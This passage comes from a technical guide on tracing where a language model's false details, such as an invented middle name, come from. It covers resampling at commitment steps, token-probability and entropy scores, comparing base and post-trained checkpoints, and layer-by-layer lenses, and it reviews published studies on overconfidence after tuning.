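This answer has two commitment steps. At "full", the model became very likely to give a middle name, and at "Rose" it picked which one. Blocking the word "Rose" would mostly produce other invented names, but an instruction not to give full names might prevent the error. The rates can also fall between steps, as they did here when the answer opened with the surname alone. A search that repeatedly halves the text can therefore miss a jump, so it's safer to start with cuts spread over the whole answer.

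The size of a jump also limits how probable the token was. Let r be the rate of the false content before a token, and r(w) the rate after the model has written token w. Then

r = Σ p(w) × r(w), with the sum over all possible tokens w,

where p(w) is the probability of w under the decoding settings in use. No single term can exceed the total, so p(w) ≤ r / r(w). In the table, "full" raised the rate of middle names from 15% to 90%, so its own probability was at most 0.15/0.90, or about 17%. A token that the model was almost certain to write cannot raise the rate much. Every large jump therefore involves some luck, and the investigator can ask what made the unlucky token possible.

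A hundred continuations are enough to detect a jump of this size. The 95% intervals are 9% to 23% before "full" and 83% to 94% after it. Bigelow and colleagues drew 30 continuations for each alternative token. With 30 draws, a rate of 50% has a 95% interval from 33% to 67%, so smaller changes would be hard to see. They also weighted each continuation by its probability. This seems to count likely continuations twice, since they already turn up more often, and a simple count avoids the problem.

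Bigelow and colleagues scanned every position, which took about a million tokens per answer and cost around $2 with GPT-3.5. To find abrupt changes, or breaks, automatically, they measured how far the distribution of final answers had moved from its starting point and fitted straight lines to those distances. They counted an answer as having a break if the evidence favoured at least one break over none by more than nine to one. On 30 questions per task, the share of answers with a break ranged from none for tracking coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of four names, and was 32% for questions that require several facts. Most answers without a break had kept one outcome throughout.

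If "Rose" is already very common when nothing of the answer is kept, there is no commitment step to find in the text.

The candidates should include ordinary words and punctuation as well as names and dates. In one arithmetic problem, the most common final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". An investigator who checked only the numbers would have missed this.

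### Why the first false token stands out

When the false content takes several tokens, uncertainty is usually highest at the first one. If "Rosalind" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, as in the earlier example, the uncertainty was mostly about which name to write, and little remained about how to finish it. The 0.90 is the probability of "alind" given that the text already has "Ros", so it can be high even when Rosalind is the wrong name.

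Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked the passages that a source document contradicts or does not support. They recovered the token probabilities of four chat models (three sizes of Llama 2 and one version of Mistral 7B). Each model's answers contained about 1,400 to 1,950 false passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens. They then used AUROC to measure how well entropy and similar scores separated false tokens from all others. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false token scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing would give 0.5.

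For the first token of a false passage, entropy reached an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens, every score was only slightly above 0.5. First-token results within single answers varied a lot, so the average is a weak guide to any one case. The comparison group contained all the supported tokens, including many easily predicted function words and word endings, so part of the 0.8 probably reflects the difference between starting a fact and continuing a phrase, whether or not the fact is true.

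The annotations in RAGTruth also show how false words cluster. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, found that a false word followed another false word 90.2% of the time, but followed a supported word only 0.6% of the time. Itkin attributes this to models building on their own errors. Some of it comes from the annotation itself, since annotators mark whole phrases, and every word in a false phrase counts as false. (Itkin uses the pattern to train a detector, a method that belongs with the other trained detectors.)

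Diagnosis therefore starts at the first token of the false phrase and works backwards. Averaging probabilities over the whole phrase would make the model look more certain than it was at the step that mattered. In the distribution from the replay, where "Marsh" has 0.50 and "Rose" 0.15, the entropy after "Elena" is 1.70. If the model then gives "Marsh" a probability of 0.97 after "Elena Rose", with three other tokens at 0.01 each, the entropy falls to 0.17 (again illustrative).

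### Why flagging every improbable token fails

Treating every improbable token as suspect would avoid the need for resampling. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested this on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, later published as *HalluEntity*. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, such as "March 9, 1941" or "strategic thinking", and labelled each true or false. About 15% were false. They then computed token probabilities for the text with 17 open-weight models, ranging from about 3 billion to 141 billion parameters.

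With Llama3-8B, the simplest score, the negative log-probability, caught 74% of the false units at its best threshold. But only 18% of the units it flagged were false, compared with 15% for flagging at random, so it must have flagged about 60% of all units. Entropy caught 86% of the false units, and 17% of the units it flagged were false. In most model families, using a larger model made almost no difference.

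One reason is that names, titles and dates are hard to predict even when they are true. A reader who knows that a biography will mention an actor's films still can't be sure which one comes first. The scoring models were also least confident about the first words of a sentence and became more confident as it went on, but only 9% of the first six words were false, compared with 36% of the last six. The simplest score therefore raised more false alarms at the start and missed more errors towards the end.

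A more elaborate score called Focus did better. It covers only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and rates a word as more suspect the more the model attended to suspect earlier words. It caught 66% of the false units, but only 38% of its flags were correct.

Unlike in forced replay, the scoring models in the study had not written the biographies, so the model that wrote a false date may have given it a high probability even if Llama3-8B did not. The results are still a good reason not to treat a low probability as evidence of falsehood. The investigator should start from a word already known to be false or unsupported and use the probabilities to find where it came from.

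Entropy is also unreliable for finding where an answer starts. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) collected 500 full-sentence answers from a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The highest-entropy token was the first token of the actual answer in only 20% of these sentences, and within one position of it in 32%. Entropy can be high because several phrasings are likely, even when the model strongly favours one answer. It is therefore useful for choosing where to cut, but identifying the step at which the false word was chosen requires the resampled rates.

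### Adding up spellings and names

Probability can be spread over several ways of writing the same thing. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The token "Saint" has a probability of 0.244, "C" (for "Cathedral") 0.131 and "St" 0.115. All forms of the right answer together have 0.501. The wrong token "Mos" has 0.312, but greedy decoding picks it because it is the most probable single token.

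To measure this, they define the probability mass on a concept c at position t:

P_mass(t; c) = Σ p(v | the prompt and the answer so far), with the sum over the tokens v in S(c),

where S(c) contains the first token of every accepted way of writing c. They took the accepted answers from the question sets, usually 5 to 20 per question. Each answer went in as originally written, in lower case and capitalised, with and without a leading space. After removing duplicates, this typically gave 12 to 20 first tokens.

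The insertion probability is a sum of this kind, with "any middle name" as the concept. In the replay distribution it is 0.50, the same as the probability of "Marsh", although no single middle name has a probability above 0.15. The probability of "Rose" is a separate sum over the spellings of that name.

First tokens are enough only if they identify the concept. Suppose one of the ten small entries in the distribution is "Ros", at 0.01. It could begin Rosalind, Rosemary or an unusual split of "Rose". All of these are middle names, so the whole 0.01 belongs in the insertion probability, but only part of it belongs to "Rose". A token such as "Mar" would be harder to place, because it could begin either the middle name "Margaret" or the surname "Marsh". The investigator then has to follow each branch further. The exact probability of a name is

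P(name) = Σ p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × …, with the sum over all its spellings and token splits.

Each product must run to the end of the word, since "Rose" followed by "mary" is a different name. Forced replay gives every factor in the product. This takes more work than adding up first-token probabilities, but it is usually necessary because so many personal names begin the same way.

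### When the right answer had some of the probability

Yeom and colleagues used their measure to check whether models give the right answer substantial probability when they write a wrong one. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the nine corresponding base models. Each model answered 3,000 short factual questions under greedy decoding. A response counted as wrong if it contained none of the accepted answers. The instruction-tuned models usually began directly with the answer, so the researchers treated the first token as the commitment step.

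In 16% to 47% of the instruction-tuned models' errors, the first tokens of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. Yeom and colleagues call these errors commitment failures. The share rose with model size in both model families. The cut-off of 0.2 is arbitrary, but the share also rose with size at cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.4.

In about 20% of the commitment failures, the model's first token did not match any form of the right answer, as when it began with "Moscow" instead of "Saint Petersburg". In the other 80% or so, the first token matched but the answer then went wrong. The paper gives the example of a model writing "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith.

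The researchers compared errors in which the first token was already wrong with correct answers, using the probability of the right answer's most probable single token. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, this averaged 0.26 in 128 errors and 0.78 in 840 correct answers. Both groups had a total probability of at least 0.2 on the right answer. That total averaged about 0.26 in the errors and 0.79 in the correct answers, and in the typical error one spelling held nearly all of it. The paper's appendix thus corrects its introduction, which describes the same amount of probability spread over more spellings. The comparison is also partly circular, because a right token that is less probable than a wrong one can't have a probability above 0.5.

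A direct test confirms that split spellings explain few of these errors. The researchers grouped different spellings of the same answer and picked the group with the largest total probability. This corrected 5.7% of the first-token errors in the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model and 2.4% in its instruction-tuned version. For the largest Qwen model, it corrected 6.7% in the base version and 1.8% in the instruction-tuned version.

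The comparison with base models depends on which quantity one looks at:

| Model | Commitment failures, instruction-tuned | Commitment failures, base | Wrong token's probability, instruction-tuned | Wrong token's probability, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.8 billion | 16% | 15% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 41% | 42% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 16% | 18% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 47% | 40% | 0.49 | 0.33 |

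The failure rates are shares of all errors, and the last two columns cover only errors in which the first token was wrong. The rates are similar before and after instruction tuning, so tuning can't be the main reason they rise with size. Confidence in the wrong token, however, grew with size in the tuned models and stayed near 0.3 in the base models. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, combined with scale, makes the model more confident in its choices, whether they are right or wrong.

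The table omits the Qwen base models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, where the failure rate was 2% or lower. These models often began with a line break instead of an answer, so the first token was the wrong place to measure them.

### Whether the model had the right name

The paper's measurements don't establish its subtitle's claim that larger models "misfire despite knowing the answer". In the Adam Smith example, the probability of the token "Adam" is counted as probability for Adam Smith, but the same token also begins Adam Levine and every other Adam. Suppose a model gives "Adam" a probability of 0.60 and then gives "Smith" 0.05 (illustrative numbers). The full name has a probability of only 0.03, although the first token is far above the cut-off of 0.2.

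Yeom and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix. They also prove that P_mass differs from the model's probability for the concept itself by at most

(1 − γ) + (K − 1)ε,

where K is the number of competing concepts. The term γ is the chance that an answer expressing the right concept starts with one of the listed tokens. The term ε is the largest chance that an answer expressing some other concept does. For two people called Adam, ε is close to 1, so the bound no longer limits the error.

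About 80% of the commitment failures had a first token that matched the right answer's, so the problem affects most of the reported cases. These errors don't show that the full right answer was available. Some may be genuine commitment failures, but only the probability of the whole name could show which. Apart from spellings missing from the list, the 16% to 47% is best read as an upper limit on how often the complete answer had a probability of 0.2 or more at the first position. Errors with a wrong first token are better evidence, but they made up only 3% to 10% of all errors, and even there the probability on "Saint" may belong to some other saint.

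In large instruction-tuned models, around 80% of the errors whose first token matched an accepted answer also matched one in the second token. The entropy at the second token was then only 0.05 to 0.10, which shows that the models were confident about it. The paper's example is "George Washington Carver" as a wrong answer for George Washington. But that answer contains "George Washington", so it would be correct under the paper's own rule. It therefore remains unclear what these errors looked like.

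The evidence from longer, full-sentence answers is also inconsistent. The main text reports an average probability mass of 0.77 on the right answer even when the model answered incorrectly, but the appendix reports almost none at any position. Until someone resolves this difference, the short answers are the safer evidence.

Even a probability of 0.26 on the complete right answer would be weak evidence of knowledge. Yeom and colleagues found that accuracy rose with P_mass and roughly matched it, so at a mass of 0.26 the model should be wrong most of the time. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) makes a similar inference from repeated runs of the same prompt. Some runs gave a true answer and others a false one, splitting at the first generated token, and Akarlar takes the true answers as proof that the model had the knowledge. But a model that produces common middle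 names will sometimes be right by chance about a person it has no information on.

Personal names need care because many people share each part. The user's request supplies both "Elena" and "Marsh", so a high probability on either is not evidence of what the weights contain. Even if her real middle name were Jane, the 0.10 on "Jane" in the replay distribution might reflect only how common the name is. An investigator could check by putting the names of other invented chemists in the same sentence. If "Jane" also gets about 0.10 after their first names, the figure is not evidence that the model had stored anything about Elena Marsh.

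If she has no middle name, the correct next word is "Marsh", which had a probability of 0.50. That probability doesn't show that the model had learned she has no middle name. Writers often leave out middle names they know, so a model trained on their text will also give the surname a high probability right after the first name for people who have a middle name. Asking the model whether she has a middle name would test this more directly, but the investigator should ask in a new conversation, where "Rose" is not already in the text.

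## Comparing the model before and after post-training

After finding the commitment step, an investigator can run the base model on the same text up to that point. If the base model is about as likely as the post-trained model to write "Rose" there, the preference comes from pretraining or the prompt. If it is much less likely, some stage of post-training raised the probability, and checkpoints saved between stages can narrow down which one.

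### Running each checkpoint on the same text

The procedure is forced replay with several sets of weights:

1. Get the base, instruction-tuned and final checkpoints of the same model. If their tokenisers differ, compare the probabilities of whole names instead of single tokens.
2. Cut the answer just before the commitment step and give every checkpoint the same text up to there.
3. Run the final model twice, once with the chat template and once on plain text such as "Q: Who was the chemist Elena Marsh? A: Elena". Run the other checkpoints on exactly the same plain text. A run of the base model with the template completes the comparison, but it is hard to interpret because pretraining may have included few or no examples of the template's markers.
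4. Record the probabilities of "Rose" and "Marsh" and the insertion probability in each run.
5. Repeat this with the names of other invented chemists, to see whether post-training favoured middle names in general or "Rose" after "Elena" in particular.

Suppose the base model gives the distribution from the replay example, with 0.50 on "Marsh", 0.15 on "Rose" and 0.35 on other middle names, and the final model gives 0.10 to "Marsh", 0.90 to "Rose" and almost nothing to the rest. The log-probability of "Rose" rises by ln(0.90/0.15) = 1.79 nats, the unit of natural logarithms. The odds of "Rose" against "Marsh" rise thirtyfold, from 0.15/0.50 = 0.3 to 0.90/0.10 = 9.

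The 1.79-nat increase in the log probability of "Rose" combines two changes. The probability of inserting any middle name rose from 0.50 to 0.90, which accounts for about a third of the increase. The share of that probability going to "Rose" rose from 30% to nearly 100%, which accounts for the other two-thirds. Post-training also did more than sharpen the distribution as a lower temperature would, because "Marsh" was the most likely token in the base model and lowering the temperature would have kept it first.

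Comparing the models only at the commitment step can miss an earlier change. For the answer "Her full name was Elena Rose Marsh", the base model might give "Rose" as high a probability after "Her full name was Elena" as the post-trained model does, but rarely write "full". Comparing both models' log-probabilities for every token in the answer up to "Rose" can reveal this difference.

### How a reward changes the odds

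Reinforcement learning usually maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give an objective equivalent to

average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ reference),

where the KL divergence is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of the logarithm of the tuned probability divided by the reference probability. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ReMiT*, give the distribution that maximises this objective. For a whole answer y with reward r(y), it is

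p_tuned(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z. The odds between the two answers therefore change by a factor of exp(reward gap/β), and a thirtyfold change at β = 0.1 needs a gap of 0.1 × ln 30 = 0.34.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which raters preferred, and treats the chance of preferring an answer as 1/(1 + exp(−reward gap)). At a reward gap of 0.34, raters would prefer the answer with "Rose" only 58% of the time. A slight preference among raters could therefore turn a name that the base model writes occasionally into one that the tuned model writes nearly always.

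The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. The reference is also typically the instruction-tuned model, as Clay and colleagues point out, so the calculation doesn't cover any change that instruction tuning made first. And probably no rater ever judged a biography of Elena Marsh. The 0.34 is the reward gap that would explain the change, and the model may have generalised it from biographies of other people. (Researchers have traced some odd habits to biases in reward models, which comes up with the tracing of features.)

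The reward goes to the whole answer, so it can raise the probability of "Rose" only through the answers that "Rose" leads to. In the ideal solution, the tuned probability of a token w is proportional to

p_ref(w) × E[exp(r/β)],

with the average taken over the reference model's continuations after w. When β is small, the best continuations dominate this average. If half the continuations earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0, the effective reward at β = 0.1 is 0.93, not 0.5. The 0.34 is therefore a gap in ordinary expected reward only if rewards vary little among the continuations of each name.

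Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that to make a whole class of answers more likely, a model has to reweight each next token according to the chance that the answer will end up in that class. In the earlier example of cut answers, 5% of continuations contained "Rose" after "Her" and 28% did after "Her full". Suppose post-training multiplies the weight of every answer containing "Rose" by 30. The weight of "full" then grows by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.28 = 9.1, and the total weight of all tokens at that position by 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. If "full" started at 15%, it ends at 56% (also illustrative), even though post-training favored only the name.

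### Why a tuned probability is no longer a forecast

In a base model, the 0.15 on "Rose" is an estimate of how often text like this continues with "Rose". Such estimates tend to be calibrated because, as Kalai and colleagues argue, correcting a consistent error in them is an easy way to lower the cross-entropy loss. Training on a reward doesn't push probabilities towards calibration in this way. The tuned model's 0.90 is how often the model will write "Rose" at temperature 1, which can be far from the frequency in real text.

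To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When base models answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated, whatever their size, while many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. These results are averages over many questions, so they don't guarantee that the base model's figure for one chemist is accurate.

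OpenAI had already documented the loss of calibration in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which compared the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Later developers have mostly not reported calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent models.

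Independent tests on open-weight models fill some of the gap. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models on multiple-choice questions. It measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On the same plain prompt, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised ECE by 13.1 points, from about 6% to 19%. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) shows that, on text in general, instruction tuning lowered the entropy of models' distributions and made the models worse at predicting real text.

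Fine-tuning can make token probabilities more useful. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well average token probability ranked good outputs above bad ones, with 0 meaning no better than chance. Supervised fine-tuning on an English–Afrikaans task raised this score from 0.09 to 0.37, but the score stayed near zero on a set of mathematics problems. Better ranking doesn't guarantee better calibration, because a model can assign lower probabilities to its errors than to its correct answers and still be far too confident in both.

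### Confident errors in five pairs of models

In their September 2026 preprint *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues counted models' high-confidence errors. They put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was 0.95 or above. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

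| Model pair | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Ratio | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Same share, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20 | 4% | 23% |

Some of the tenfold to 35-fold rise comes from tuned models giving confident answers more often, whether correct or not. But a confident answer also became three to ten times as likely to be wrong. Yeom and colleagues' measurements at the first token are consistent with this.

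The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities is a weak measure of confidence in a fact. If the first token of a name has a probability of 0.60 and nine predictable tokens follow at nearly 1, the mean is about 0.95. In a three-token answer, the first token needs a probability of at least 0.86 to reach the same mean. A change in answer length can move errors across the threshold even when the name's probability has not risen.

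All five tuned models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than their base models. The test may have put them at a disadvantage, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the chat prompts had none. Lower accuracy can't explain much of the rise, however, since the tuned models made only 14% to 24% more errors in total. Faulty marking doesn't explain it either. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false.

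A more serious problem is that the paper's tables disagree. The Llama-3.1 base model has 38 confident errors in one table, 63 in another and 23 in a third. For Qwen3-8B, the count rises after tuning from 50 to 1,768 in one place (35-fold) and from 92 to 924 in another (10-fold). In the breakdown by question set, accuracy goes up after tuning instead of down. The counts for these five pairs rise at least tenfold in every version, so the direction seems reliable, but the exact ratios are not.

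### Separating the weights from the chat template

The chat template could raise the probability of "Rose" without any help from the new weights. Huang and colleagues tested this by also giving three of the tuned models a plain question-and-answer prompt:

| Model | Base, plain prompt with examples | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
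| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that the weights account for most of the increase, because without the template confident errors are still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. But subtracting the base models' counts shows that 51% of the additional errors remain without the template in Mistral, 34% in Qwen and 15% in Llama. The weights clearly matter in all three models, but in Qwen and Llama most of the additional errors appear only with the template.

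The tuned models' plain prompt also lacks the instruction and the two worked examples that the base models received, although the paper describes the two prompts as identical. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense used the same plain prompt for base and tuned models. In their multiple-choice test, tuning raised the ECE by 13.1 points, and adding the template raised it by another 2.7. The template's share of the increase probably depends on the model and the task, so an investigator has to measure it for the prompt in question.

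The same team asked models whether a given answer was correct and measured the probability of "true". That probability was 16 points higher on average when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the identical answer appeared in the user's. Asking the model right after the biography whether "Rose" is correct is therefore likely to overstate its confidence. Moving the name into the user's message reduces this effect.

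### Finding the stage that made the difference

Developers of some open models publish a checkpoint from every stage of training. Huang and colleagues used Tülu 3, a series built on Llama-3.1-8B. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after instruction tuning, 621 after DPO, and 852 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 8%, 12% and 13%. Answers averaged roughly three tokens at every stage, so length is not the main cause of the increase. The average entropy at the first token, which doesn't depend on length, fell from 3.63 to 1.94.

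In a second series, built on Mistral-7B, the base model made 186 confident errors, compared with 13 after instruction tuning and 655 after DPO. The count fell after instruction tuning because that model answered in full sentences, and ordinary variation in wording pulled its average confidence below the 0.95 threshold. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the instruction-tuned model had 1,473 confident errors and the base model had 1,341. The DPO model's wrong answers averaged 41 tokens, so this series is a poor basis for comparing counts.

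Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar progression in a different task. They asked models to pick options at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and measured the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the requested and actual frequencies. For OLMo-2, another series with published stages, the distance grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra pretraining on code did not increase the distance for Qwen2.5, which went from 0.20 in the base model to 0.17, while the instruction-tuned version reached 0.54.

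They also blended weights, using

base weights + α × (tuned weights − base weights),

with the prompt held fixed. As α went from 0 to 1 in Qwen2.5, the average probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. An investigator with both checkpoints could plot the probability of "Rose" against α in the same way. A steady rise would be good evidence that the change in weights is responsible, though the blends are not real stages of training and can't date the change.

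The role of instruction tuning is less settled. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a DPO version, and found that only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. Their theory predicts this, because instruction tuning, like pretraining, minimises cross-entropy. In the Tülu series, however, confident errors had already quadrupled by the end of instruction tuning. This may be because minimising cross-entropy matches a model to its training examples. If the example dialogues nearly always give a definite answer, the model will learn to give one too.

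Huang and colleagues' training experiments are the most direct evidence about DPO. They started with a tuned Mistral model that made 1,615 confident errors. After eight passes over 3,000 preference pairs, it made 2,409, and its accuracy had fallen to 43.8%, from 47.6% after the first pass. They then changed the training objective so that widening the reward gap beyond a cap brought no further improvement, and they set the cap lower where the reference model was uncertain. After eight passes, this version made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than ordinary DPO, and its accuracy was still 47.6%. The difference after one pass was only 2%.

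They argue that ordinary DPO always has an incentive to widen the gap between two answers, however wide it already is. This is true for a pair that raters always order the same way. If raters disagree about similar pairs, the opposing pressures balance at a finite gap, as in the 58% example above. (The paper also follows the growing confidence through the network's layers, which belongs with the layer-by-layer readings.)

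### Why confident errors come back

Resampling seldom corrects these errors. Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers for each of 1,000 confident errors and report that, at temperature 0.7, 68.4% persisted in Mistral and 72.3% in Qwen3-8B. At temperature 1, these figures fell to 44.1% and 49.5%, but the correct answer appeared in only about 12% of Mistral's draws.

It isn't clear what "persisted" means. The main text describes 68.4% as a share of errors, while the appendix describes such figures as shares of generated answers. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the probabilities. A three-token answer with a geometric mean of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.86, so it should return in at least 86% of draws at temperature 1, not 44%. The figures fit the probabilities much better if they count errors that came back in all ten draws.

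Detectors that depend on disagreement between samples miss persistent errors. One such detector, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Huang and colleagues report that its AUROC for telling correct answers from errors fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones, which is close to guessing. They don't break these numbers down by model. In a separate test of only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, agreement between ten samples scored 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen. Low scores are expected in this test because near-certain answers leave little disagreement to measure. The entropy of the next-token distribution did somewhat better on the same answers, at 0.69 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen.

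### When tuning changes only a few words

Lin and colleagues reported in 2023 that base and tuned models usually rank the same token first, and that the exceptions are mostly stylistic. A later paper, *ReMiT*, compares the probabilities that a base model and a reinforcement-trained model give to each token of the same text. In its examples, the large differences are also confined to a few tokens, often connectives such as "Therefore". Post-training can still contribute to false facts without changing which token ranks first. For example, it can raise the top token's probability from 0.50 to 0.95, which a count of top-ranked tokens can't detect. Huang and colleagues' confident errors depend on this kind of change.

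A stylistic word can also determine a factual one, as "full" did in the example of cut answers. If post-training made only that word more likely, the base and final models could assign the same probabilities to the name after the same text and still differ greatly in how often they invent one.

The comparison also depends on the choice of base checkpoint. Many developers end pretraining with a phase on selected high-quality text, called mid-training. *ReMiT* reports that this phase alone moved a base model's token probabilities much closer to those of the final model. If the public "base" model was saved after mid-training, a small difference between it and the final model doesn't rule out an effect of the mid-training data.

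### Post-training also teaches models to decline

Huang and colleagues prompted the models for "only the entity name", which left little room to admit ignorance. Outside such tests, tuned models often decline to answer, as GPT-5-mini did on most of Kalai and colleagues' questions. Under the reward formula, post-training can lower or raise the odds of "Rose". It lowers them if raters or graders score an invented name below an omission. If a wrong name and an omission both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has the higher expected reward.

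Huang and colleagues told models to reply "I do not know" unless completely confident. In Qwen3-8B this removed 75% of the confident errors, but also about a third of the correct answers. In Mistral it removed only 8% of the confident errors. The paper concludes that no remedy applied at the time of use removes more than about 8% of confident errors, but it counts only remedies that keep at least 97% of correct answers. That threshold is sensible for a question-answering service but too strict for a biography, where leaving out a middle name does little harm.

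A readiness to decline is not the same as an awareness of error, though. When the researchers asked the DPO version of Tülu 3 to review its answers, it withdrew almost all of them, including 98% of the correct ones. For "Rose", the investigator should record how likely each checkpoint is to leave the name out or to state that it is unknown. Post-training may have made both the invented name and the refusal more likely, depending on how the user asks. (The internal mechanism for declining comes up with the tracing of features.)

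### When no base checkpoint is public

For most commercial models, only the developer can run this comparison. An outside investigator can run the same prompts through the base and post-trained versions of another developer's open-weight model. If post-training raises the probability of inserting the word in that model, it becomes a more plausible cause in the closed model, although the two developers used different data and raters. Comparing dated versions of the closed model's own service is more direct, but a new version may also have a new base model.

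Jang and colleagues tried another approach, asking the model for the whole distribution in one answer. GPT-4o failed badly at drawing options with stated probabilities, with an average distance of 0.52 from the target, but came within 0.03 when asked to list the probabilities instead. The target was in the prompt, so listing it took little more than copying. Their survey test is more informative. On 100 opinion questions, GPT-4o's direct estimates of how Americans had answered were 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated respondents.

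An investigator could ask a closed model, in a new conversation, to estimate how a biography of Elena Marsh would continue after "Elena". If it estimates a 5% chance of "Rose" but writes that name in 90% of samples, its samples are much more concentrated than its estimate. The estimate doesn't recover the base model's distribution, because the tuned weights produce it too. A 90% rate in the final model is compatible with a base model that gave "Rose" 90% or one that gave it 15%.

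## Reading the model's prediction at each layer

Comparing checkpoints can show which stage of training made "Rose" more likely, but not how the network arrives at the name within a single forward pass. An investigator with access to the weights can study this by reading the residual stream after every layer. A lens translates the vector at each layer into a ranking of words, which shows at which layer "Rose" first ranks highly and at which layer it overtakes "Marsh".

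### Three lenses

Let h be the residual-stream vector after some layer, at the position of "Elena". The logit lens, which dates from 2020, treats h as if it were the final vector. It applies the model's final rescaling, written norm below, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W:

p = softmax(W · norm(h)).

The logit lens shows the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. It needs no training, and after the last layer it gives the model's real next-token distribution. At earlier layers, it may miss information held in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

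The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(Ah + b)).

Researchers train A and b to make the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible. But a correction trained this way can learn to produce likely words that the vector doesn't hold. For example, if biographies often continue a first name with one of a few common middle names, the tuned lens may produce those names from a vector that holds little more than "first name in a biography".

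Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector alters another. They computed the Jacobian from each layer's vector to the final one and averaged it:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), over 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards.

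The reading is then softmax(W · norm(Jh)). If J is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and differ more in earlier ones.

The average includes later positions, so the J-lens also picks up words the model may write later or never write at all. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" across a range of layers. It switched to "edly", the next token, only in the final layers.

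The choice of lens depends on the question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes the logit and tuned lenses, which mainly estimate the next token, from the J-lens, which describes how the current vector influences the model's outputs. The logit lens is the better starting point for comparing "Rose" with "Marsh" as the next token. The surname will follow whether or not a middle name comes first, so the J-lens may rank "Marsh" highly in both cases. The J-lens is more useful for checking whether "Rose" was already present in the middle layers or at an earlier position in the text.

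The tuned lens can show how early the output becomes predictable, but it is a poor guide to intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on prompts with an unstated intermediate step, it tended to show the final answer instead of that step.

### The middle name, layer by layer

The procedure builds on forced replay:

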